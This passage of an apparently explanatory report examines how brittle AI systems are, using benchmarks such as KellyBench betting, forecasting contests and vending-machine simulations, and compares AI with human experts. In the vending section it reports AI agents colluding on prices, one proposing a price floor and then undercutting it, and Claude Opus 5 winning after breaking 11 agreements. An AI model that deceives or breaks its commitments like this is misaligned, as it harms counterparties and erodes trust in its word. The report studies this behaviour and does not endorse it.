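The family versions extend these standards to related prompts. Family pass^4, which the researchers call the reliability floor, requires consistent success across repeated attempts and all variants in a family. Family pass@4 is more lenient and allows failed attempts as long as one succeeds.

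The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model in the main comparison scored 18.6% on family pass^4.

A score of 85.8% is not low for a test that requires 16 correct answers per family, from four attempts at each of four prompts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it will get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Users can therefore learn to check a model's reading of pictures more carefully than its arithmetic.

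The 85.8% figure doesn't apply to easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. If each model has a 1% chance of failing a prompt on any attempt, the prompt has an 18% chance of getting into the test (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the chance of failure is 20%, the prompt is almost certain to get in. The test therefore overrepresents prompts that language models tend to fail. The researchers also wanted prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The test is useful for finding weak spots, but an office that wants to know how often a model will fail at its own routine work would have to test the model repeatedly on a sample of that work.

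### Which kind of brittleness each test detects

WILDS and ARC-AGI test for brittleness in McCarthy's sense, which is failure just beyond a system's expertise. Measuring effective robustness also tests for it, as long as the new data are new to the program. ImageNetV2 is a weaker test because its images differ little from the training images. *The Illusion of Thinking* mixed unfamiliar puzzles with long ones, which made its results easy to dispute.

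GSM-Symbolic and Brittlebench test for sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call this a robustness issue, in which performance looks adequate but is unstable, and distinguish it from plain inability. Humanity's First Exam tests for this sensitivity with variants of its questions. It also repeats identical questions, which measures whether a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same.

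To see whether performance drops suddenly, researchers have to increase the difficulty step by step, because a single before-and-after comparison can't show this. When Romanou and colleagues added more and more typos, the accuracy of two large open-weight models declined fairly steadily, but large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

Only ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing the remaining kind of brittleness, which is breakdown when events are linked or affect themselves. A wasted move in one of its games can spoil later moves, just as a bad trade can spoil later trades. But the games always respond to the same move in the same way, so a player who has worked out the rules can rely on them until the end, whereas borrowers and share traders may change how they respond.

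## Measuring decisions in linked and changing environments

Football betting is a good test of decisions in a changing world. Teams get better and worse, a bettor who loses money in August has less to stake in September, and the bookmakers' odds provide a strong forecast for comparison.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents by having them bet through a replay of the 2023–24 season of England's Premier League. Before each of 120 matchdays, an agent saw the matches and the odds. It could bet on a home win, an away win, a draw, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then got the results before the next matchday. It could also write and run its own forecasting programs, using match results since 1993 and statistics on individual players since 2008. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but a penny was enough.

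### How much to stake

An agent's reward after each matchday was the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, the money it had to bet with. On this scale, losing half the bankroll costs as much as doubling it earns. In 1956, John Kelly worked out which stake makes the logarithm grow fastest. If a bet wins with probability p and then pays a profit of r pounds per pound staked, the bettor should stake this fraction of the bankroll:

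f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

If f is negative, the bettor should not bet at all.

For example, if a bet pays £2 profit per pound and wins 40% of the time, the best stake is (2 × 0.4 − 0.6) / 2, or 10% of the bankroll. The table shows what £100 becomes after 100 such bets, if exactly 40 of them win.

| Stake each time | Final bankroll |
|---|---|
| 10% | £264 |
| 20% | £107 |
| 30% | £7 |

All three bettors have found a good bet, yet the boldest loses nearly everything. Overestimating the chance of winning is also dangerous. If the bet really wins only a third of the time, as the odds imply, a bettor who thinks the chance is 40% and stakes 10% of their money will typically have about £39 left. Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, therefore staked only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends.

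To make money, a bettor needs forecasts that are more accurate than the odds by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. In KellyBench, the chances implied by the odds add up to about 105.3%. A bettor who knows no more than the bookmaker therefore loses about 5% of each stake on average.

### A losing season

Every model lost money on average over its five runs:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
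|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six went bankrupt.

The first match of the season shows how a correct formula can produce a bad bet. Newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied that Burnley had about a 12% chance of winning, but a program written by Claude Opus 4.6 put it at 40%. With a 40% chance and a profit of £7 per pound on a winning bet, Kelly's formula gave a stake of 32% of the agent's money. The agent cautiously bet a quarter of that, £17 of its £220, and lost. With the bookmaker's 12%, the formula would have given a stake of zero.

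Newly promoted teams caused problems throughout, and in 22 of the 25 runs the agent had no general method for handling them. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the league records, which began in 1993, contained none of its matches. In one GLM-5 run, the agent identified this gap and skipped Luton's matches all season, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. The season was also unusual, with 3.28 goals per match instead of the historical 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97.

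Some agents found their mistakes but did not correct them. A GLM-5 run always put the chance of a draw at 25%. It correctly attributed part of its losses to this figure in three critiques of its own work, but did not change it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for Kelly's formula but never ran it, because it kept sending badly formatted commands. It eventually staked 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident.

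Runs in which the agent kept adapting lost 11% on average, while runs in which it never adapted lost 70%. But the most adaptive runs came from the two strongest models, which may have done better for other reasons. Claude's most profitable run didn't adapt during the season, and a GPT-5.4 run that constantly switched between four betting rules lost 33%.

### What losing to a bookmaker proves

An average loss of 8% is close to what the bookmaker's margin alone would cause. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per run. Over that many bets, a bettor with forecasts exactly as good as the bookmaker's, staking 1.4% of the starting bankroll each time, would also expect to lose about 8%. Bettors as a group pay the margin, so most ordinary people would probably lose money too. The Premier League is also one of the most efficient betting markets, and its final odds can reflect late news, such as an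 injury, that the agents never saw.

Grady and colleagues had two people try the task, each with a week to build a forecasting program. One had two years' experience of modelling football and made 5.1%. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than the average run of any AI model, but neither was typical of people in general, and one season is little evidence. The experienced modeller placed only 39 bets and, by that person's own probabilities, had a 38% chance of losing money. A standard football model published in 1997 lost 15.4%. Grady and colleagues write at one point that this model beat all the AI agents, but in their table GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than it did.

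Because luck plays a large part in a single season, the researchers also asked experts from betting funds to write a 52-point checklist of good practice. It gives points for practices such as handling promoted teams separately and staking a fraction of the amount the Kelly formula recommends. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 26.5% of the points, while the person who made a profit got 73.1%. These scores depend on the experts' opinion of good practice, but a few lucky goals affect them less than they affect profit.

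Giving Claude over 30 research papers didn't help, and neither did switching to Claude Code, its developer's programming software. But when the researchers gave Claude the checklist, its score rose to 55% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. This result comes from only three runs, but it suggests that Claude could carry out better methods than it chose by itself.

Another weakness of a replay is that the results may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 correctly recalled in its reasoning that Burnley lost that first match 0–3. The researchers had told agents to bet by fixed rules rather than from memory, and saw no sign of cheating. If memory did influence the bets, it should have improved them, so it can't explain the losses.

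### A World Cup without spoilers

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four models on matches that hadn't happened yet, so the models could not have memorised the results. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, every model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of pretend money.

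The Brier score is the average squared error already used for the lender's forecasts, with the squared errors for a match's three possible results added together. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives each result a probability of one third would score 0.667. The betting market scored 0.469 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.471. Grok and Claude were slightly ahead of the market on the logarithmic score, another standard measure. After 104 matches, these differences are too small to rank the models and the market.

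The models may have done little more than repeat the market odds. Their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the odds, and all four models rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. People who relied on several of them would therefore tend to get wrong predictions for the same matches.

Claude's forecasts had the best Brier score of the four models, but it lost 18% of the money it staked, mostly by betting on draws and underdogs. Grok made 10%, ChatGPT 8% and Gemini 4%. A bettor who put $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any model, because favourites won more often than the odds implied. The models' returns are therefore weak evidence of how skilled they were at betting. Each match also came with a new $100, so an early loss couldn't ruin a model as it could in KellyBench.

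### Live contests with skilled forecasters

Other tests compare AI systems with people rather than with a bookmaker. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks these bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

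| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the last difference is far from significant (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the teams are equal. For the spring tournament, Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. But the bots have clearly come much closer since 2025. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

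ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures AI systems against "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, on questions where always answering 50% would score 0.25. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

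The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also lists this weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose Pros answer the same questions as the bots during the same tournament.

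On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters also see the current price on a prediction market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. Equal scores on these questions may therefore mean only that people and machines both stayed close to the market price.

Some AI forecasters seem to beat markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup in September for the first time. It also reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer behind another system, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Losing bettors rarely attract attention, so these cases don't show how the average AI bettor fares. But they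 do make it risky to conclude from KellyBench that AI can't bet profitably.

All of these contests test prediction in a changing world, but a bad forecast on one question has no effect on the next. KellyBench also tests whether an agent can act on its predictions for months without going broke.

### Forecasts that have to agree

A forecaster can score well on separate questions without understanding how they are linked. If a model gives a 60% chance that a party will win and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one answer must be wrong. Someone who sold a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whoever won.

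Researchers can check for such contradictions without waiting for the election. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time, failed this test on 43% of question pairs. It failed on 27% of pairs that asked the same thing in different words. The researchers then adjusted its forecasts to make the answers to opposite questions agree, and after four rounds the failure rates were 9% and 17%. These results are too old to reveal much about current models. Agreement also doesn't make a forecast accurate, since a model that answered 50% to everything would pass both checks.

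Answers to conditional questions must be consistent with each other in a more complicated way. If a party has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a recession is 20% if it wins and 10% if it loses, then the overall chance of a recession must be 15%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they had no new measurements.

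Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a government what to do. A recession might be more likely after one party wins only because a weak economy helped that party win. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused, which they can't do with an election.

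### When the world reacts to the agent

Bets in KellyBench don't change the odds or the results, so an agent can bet £10,000 at the same odds as a penny. Real bettors often can't. In pool betting, for example, the winners share all the money staked. If a pool holds £10,000, with £1,000 of it on one horse, each pound on that horse pays £10 if it wins. If the horse has a 15% chance of winning, a £1 bet returns £1.50 on average. But if a gambler stakes another £1,000 on it, the payout falls to £5.50 per pound and the average return to 82p, so the bet loses money on average even though the forecast is still right. Benter had to limit his stakes for this reason.

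Tests that include such reactions are rare. The best known come from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' current simulation, in which an agent runs a machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent starts with $500 and that its prices affect its sales. Its decisions therefore change the sales figures it has to learn from, as the baker's forecasts did. However, the main score is the average amount of money left at the end, which depends on haggling, bookkeeping and everything else the agent does as well as on how well it foresees customers' reactions.

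In another version, the competitors react too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the most money, $11,182 on average, and broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Each agent's best price depended on how the others would respond, so these were self-affecting events. The ranking doesn't show whether Claude predicted its rivals' reactions well or just benefited from breaking its promises, or how the models would do against human shopkeepers.

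Real customers react in ways that a simulation's designers may not think of. By August 2025, agents ran seven real machines in company offices, where customers could ask for new products in a chat channel (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). According to *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026), the first phase of one such trial, run with Anthropic, lost money as the agent's mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded. The business later did better, but the organisers had changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so nobody knows which change helped.

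AI forecasts may also be starting to affect the markets they describe. In The Straits Times article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, said AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact" on trading because some customers used it to make trading decisions, but he gave no measurement of the impact. If the effect grows, comparing AI forecasts with market prices will become harder because the prices will partly reflect AI forecasts.

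### What a better test would need

A replay, like the benchmark made from old loans, may reward mistakes because its records don't react to what the agent does. Suppose a vending machine sells 60 cans a week at $2 but would sell only 20 at $4. If an agent raises the price to $4 in a replay of a $2 week, the record still shows 60 sales, so the agent seems to earn $240 when it would actually earn $80.

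A sound test would therefore need customers or rivals who respond to the agent according to a rule that the researchers know and the agent has to discover. Before choosing a price, the agent would forecast sales at several prices. The researchers could then run a copy of the simulation from the same point for each price and compare the forecasts with the results. If the agent charged $4 and made only 20 sales, its forecast would show whether it had expected 20 and chosen that price anyway, or had wrongly expected 60.

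Each agent should also play a matching version in which demand varies just as much but does not depend on the price. If it does well there and badly when customers react to the price, their reaction is probably causing the poor performance, rather than the length of the task or the difficulty of ordering stock. Changing the customers' rule halfway through would show whether the agent notices that its old experience no longer applies.

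To support a claim about human judgement, the test would need people to play both versions, along with a simple program that tries a few prices and keeps the best, all with the same information, tools and time. None of the vending tests described here combines these features. One obstacle is cost. Grady and colleagues put a single KellyBench run with a model like GPT-5.4 at about $2,000, and at that price 20 runs of each version would cost $80,000 per model. A simulation would also test only the reactions its designers had imagined. Owners of real vending machines could provide a check by choosing prices at random on some days and comparing the sales with the agent's forecasts.

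## Whether people do better

When critics call a program brittle, they usually mean that a person would have coped. Their claim assumes that people generalise from fewer examples to more varied cases, notice when a problem is beyond their competence, and understand how events are linked and how others will react.

### Learning from few examples

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while developers train large language models on trillions. Ilievski and colleagues say people's strengths include learning from a few examples, combining familiar parts in new ways, and coping with noisy or unfamiliar data. They say statistical programs are better at handling large amounts of complex data quickly.

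A person who learns something from one example can draw on a lifetime of earlier learning. Ilievski and colleagues attribute much of the human advantage to common-sense assumptions about physics and human behaviour, which people owe to evolution, experience or both. Every learner needs assumptions. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, if every possible link between inputs and answers were equally likely, no learning method would do better on new cases than any other. An advantage therefore has to come from assumptions that suit the world.

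Programs, like people, can use prior assumptions to generalise from a single example. In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten letter from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same letter among 20 candidates. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time and a standard deep network 13.5%. A program that assumed letters consist of pen strokes chose wrongly 3.3% of the time. The researchers had supplied that assumption, and it helps only with handwriting, but it removed the human lead on that task.

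### Recognising shapes

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 neural networks in the journal *iScience*. According to the news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images became solid black silhouettes. Others kept the inner details but lost the usual outline, showing only a texture, such as fur, or many small objects side by side.

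No network matched the human pattern across all of these conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode". Networks trained on pictures and text had more human-like accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

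Earlier studies had found the same weakness. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes in a way that kept the local features but disrupted the overall shape. People found these animals harder to recognise, but the networks performed just as well, evidently because they hadn't been using the overall shape. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes another experiment, in which Baker and colleagues added tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people did as well as before.

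Researchers often explain these results by saying that networks rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when the researchers smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% when they used a 6-by-6 grid. The network therefore seems to depend mostly on local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, which survive in large pieces but not in small ones. This changes the explanation but not the conclusion about whole shapes, since the network can't be relying much on an object's overall shape if it keeps most of its accuracy when the parts are rearranged.

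Some of the gap may come from how researchers pose the task. A cat's outline filled with crosses also shows a mesh, so "chain mail" is a sensible answer unless one knows to go by the outline. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 study, used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers told people which of the two to name but gave the networks no such instruction. When the pictures had no shading to suggest depth, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the networks in 35%. But even if the texture also counts as a right answer, the networks were right only about 61% of the time, so the missing instruction can't explain the whole difference.

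It is harder to tell whether the gap comes from the networks' design or their training data. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers point out that people and networks learn in such different environments that any difference in performance could be due to the training. A child walks around objects and picks them up, while most image classifiers learn from unconnected photographs. Some recent evidence supports this explanation. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks that had learned from series of views of the same scene and information about the viewer's movement. These networks matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which the researchers describe as a first.

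Networks can also close much of the gap by training on far more images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) asked 50 people and over 1,000 networks to recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Most networks did barely better than chance, and only those trained on about five billion images came close to people. This supports the claim that people need less data, but it doesn't show that they will always recognise more. The best models have already overtaken the average person on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

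### Knowing when one is out of one's depth

McCarthy complained that MYCIN gave no sign when it had reached its limits. In the 2026 opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI systems still have a similar weakness. They trace it to poor metacognition (the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking).

Their argument starts with problems that calculation can't settle, for example because the situation is far outside past experience or the process behind it keeps changing. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, causal stories and formal methods. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". A wise person therefore checks whether a strategy has the facts it needs, chooses between strategies that disagree, and asks whether the result makes sense. One of the article's examples is a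 leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. MYCIN's advice on cholera would have failed the last check, because the patient would have died before the treatment cured the infection.

Johnson and colleagues grant that language models have rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort maths problems by the method they require and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. Prompting a model with "could you be wrong?" can lead it to consider possible errors. In their view, though, models lack the ability to weigh several perspectives and recognise which approach suits the situation.

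The article doesn't show that people do this reliably. Its examples of wise people are invented, and Johnson and colleagues accept that most humans are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. Experiments have often found people to be overconfident. Alpert and Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 40% of the ranges missed it, when only 2% should have.

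People also overestimate how well they understand familiar things. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how these worked. They noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they tried to explain, and then lowered their ratings.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians written cases to diagnose. The physicians were right 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% of the time on the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale, so it gave almost no warning that their diagnoses of the harder cases were probably wrong.

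Some people judge their own uncertainty well. In the 1970s, Murphy and Winkler found that when US weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon see whether it rains, whereas physicians often never learn how a patient's illness turned out.

Cash and colleagues (2025) found that people and language models both tended to be overconfident. The clearest difference was that people generally adjusted their estimates better after trying a task. In a sketch-recognition game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated its score at about 14. The models in this study are now old, so it isn't good evidence about current systems, but it suggests that the human advantage lies more in learning from a failure than in foreseeing it.

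### Understanding causes and other people

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, which is a reason to expect people to do better in a changing world. According to his "stable-world principle", set out in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Chess is one such situation, because its rules are fixed and a program can use millions of past games. Predicting flu is less stable, since next year's season may involve a new virus and different habits.

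Flu is one of his main examples. In 2022, he and colleagues found that a rule that used the latest official figure as its prediction was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. This is good evidence that complicated models can do worse than simple ones when conditions change, but it doesn't show that human judgement is better, because any computer can apply the simple rule. Experts have a poor record in changing conditions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock analysed tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts. Skilled forecasters have since done much better, but by the summer of 2026 the best AI forecasters on Metaculus were about level with them.

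Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that people have an advantage over language models because they can form causal theories. In their view, a language model learns from what people have already written and tends to reproduce it. A person can believe something that the existing data seem to contradict, work out what would have to be true for the belief to hold, and then run experiments to produce new data. At the end of the nineteenth century, a long record of failures suggested that heavy flying machines were impossible, and leading scientists agreed. The Wright brothers nevertheless divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and solved each one by experiment. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on all the texts available in Galileo's time would have said that the Earth was at the centre, because that was the majority view.

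Nearly everyone alive at the time would have done the same. The examples show what a few exceptional people achieved, not what a typical manager or doctor can do. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also held on to theories that the data contradicted, but they were wrong. The Wright brothers differed from them by testing their ideas, and programs can run tests too. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things. Inventing the aeroplane was far harder than working out a small game with fixed rules, but the result makes it difficult to argue that a language model can only repeat what it has read.

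People also have a limited ability to predict how others will react. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others reason this way too, the best choice is 22, and so on down to zero. When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, which made the winning number about 24. Most players seemed to think only one or two steps ahead. Someone who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost, so playing well depends on estimating how far other people will think.

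People trading for real money have shown the same weakness. In experiments published in 1988, Smith, Suchanek and Williams had people trade a share that paid a random dividend after each round, with known odds. If the average dividend is 24 cents and there are 15 rounds, the share is worth about $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last round, and every trader can work this out. Yet in 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose far above this value and then crashed. Experienced traders produced fewer of these bubbles but still produced some.

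A bank run is different because the depositors may understand one another perfectly. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Each had good reason to hurry if the others were about to withdraw, and together they caused the bank to fail. Predicting one another's reactions better would not necessarily have stopped them.

Experience can also make people worse at seeing a new solution. In 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems that needed this method, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. Most used the long method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is enough. People who hadn't practised the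 long method usually found the short one.

Experts, too, can miss a better solution because they hold on to a method that worked in earlier cases, much like a program that relies on a shortcut. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the first idea.

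### Formulas against experts

Experts usually predict no better than simple formulas, which is evidence against the idea that people's judgement is generally more flexible and better informed. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting such things as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would reoffend. In "clinical" prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, while in "statistical" prediction, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. In nearly every study, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

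Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies from medicine, psychology and related fields. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two did about equally well. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experience gave the experts no clear advantage, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

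One reason people can do worse than a formula is that they are inconsistent. Suppose a psychologist's predictions would have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome if she followed her own rule strictly. Because of tiredness, mood and the order of the cases, her actual judgements have a correlation of only 0.8 with that rule. If these variations are unrelated to the outcome, her judgements will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the outcome. A computer that learned her rule from her past judgements would therefore do better than she does. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 patients from a personality test. For most of them, a formula fitted to their judgements was more accurate than they were.

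These findings are strong evidence about routine predictions but weaker evidence about brittleness. The studies mostly tested formulas on the kinds of people researchers had developed them for, so the cases were close to the training distribution, where formulas would be expected to do well. An average over mostly ordinary cases also gives little weight to a rare case in which the formula is disastrously wrong.

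### The broken leg

Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts from a professor's habits that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he will stay at home. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. A person doesn't need data on broken legs to understand that a large plaster cast would make it hard to sit in a cinema seat.

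This is McCarthy's kind of brittleness, and the case for human judgement is strongest here. But people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and three of its 20 errors are broken legs that any attentive person would spot. An expert who reverses only those three answers raises the accuracy to 83%. But if the expert also reverses 17 others that only seem exceptional, and picks them no better than at random, about 14 of those will have been right and about three wrong. The accuracy then falls to 72%, which is lower than the formula's accuracy without the expert.

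This may help to explain why, as Ilievski and colleagues report, teams of people and AI in many domains still do worse than the better of the two would do alone. But in most of the few studies in which experts beat the formula, they had more information than the formula used. People add most when they have relevant information that the program lacks, and much less when they only weigh the same facts differently.

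### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often recognise what is happening and act without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

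Chess meets both conditions, and nursing premature babies largely does too. Kahneman and Klein cite experienced nurses who noticed a baby's infection before blood tests showed it. Picking shares fails the first condition, because any simple pattern soon disappears once investors trade on it. A psychologist who predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend in the next five years gets feedback too late and too rarely to learn much from it.

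Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein recount the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. He had plenty of practice and feedback, but like the doctors who withdrew treatment from high-risk patients, he could not tell a good prediction from a self-fulfilling one.

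Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because a coherent story can feel just as convincing when it is false. Under their conditions, intuition depends on lasting regularities, as a learning program does, which weakens the idea that people cope with a changing world and machines don't. A fire commander can learn from far fewer fires than a program could, but the commander's experience may also mislead if the way buildings burn changes.

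### When nobody can predict the outcome

A program's failure to predict an outcome proves little about machines if nobody can predict it. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their families had been evicted. The 160 teams had data on 4,242 US families, with 12,942 variables covering the period from the child's birth to age nine.

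The organisers scored the predictions by how much they improved on predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predicting the average gives an R² of 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average (1 − √0.8), and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. Many teams used complex machine learning, but the best entries did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

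The challenge didn't ask teachers, social workers or relatives for predictions, so it can't show whether they would have done better. Someone who knew a family well might have known about a coming divorce that the surveys missed. The teams also had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, which is few for nearly 13,000 variables. But 160 teams with different methods all ended up close to a four-variable formula in accuracy, so a better program is unlikely to make much difference with the same data. In 2024, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed members of 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They concluded that some of the error would remain however much researchers improved their models, since lives also depend on later events that no survey at age nine could record.

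### What makes a comparison fair

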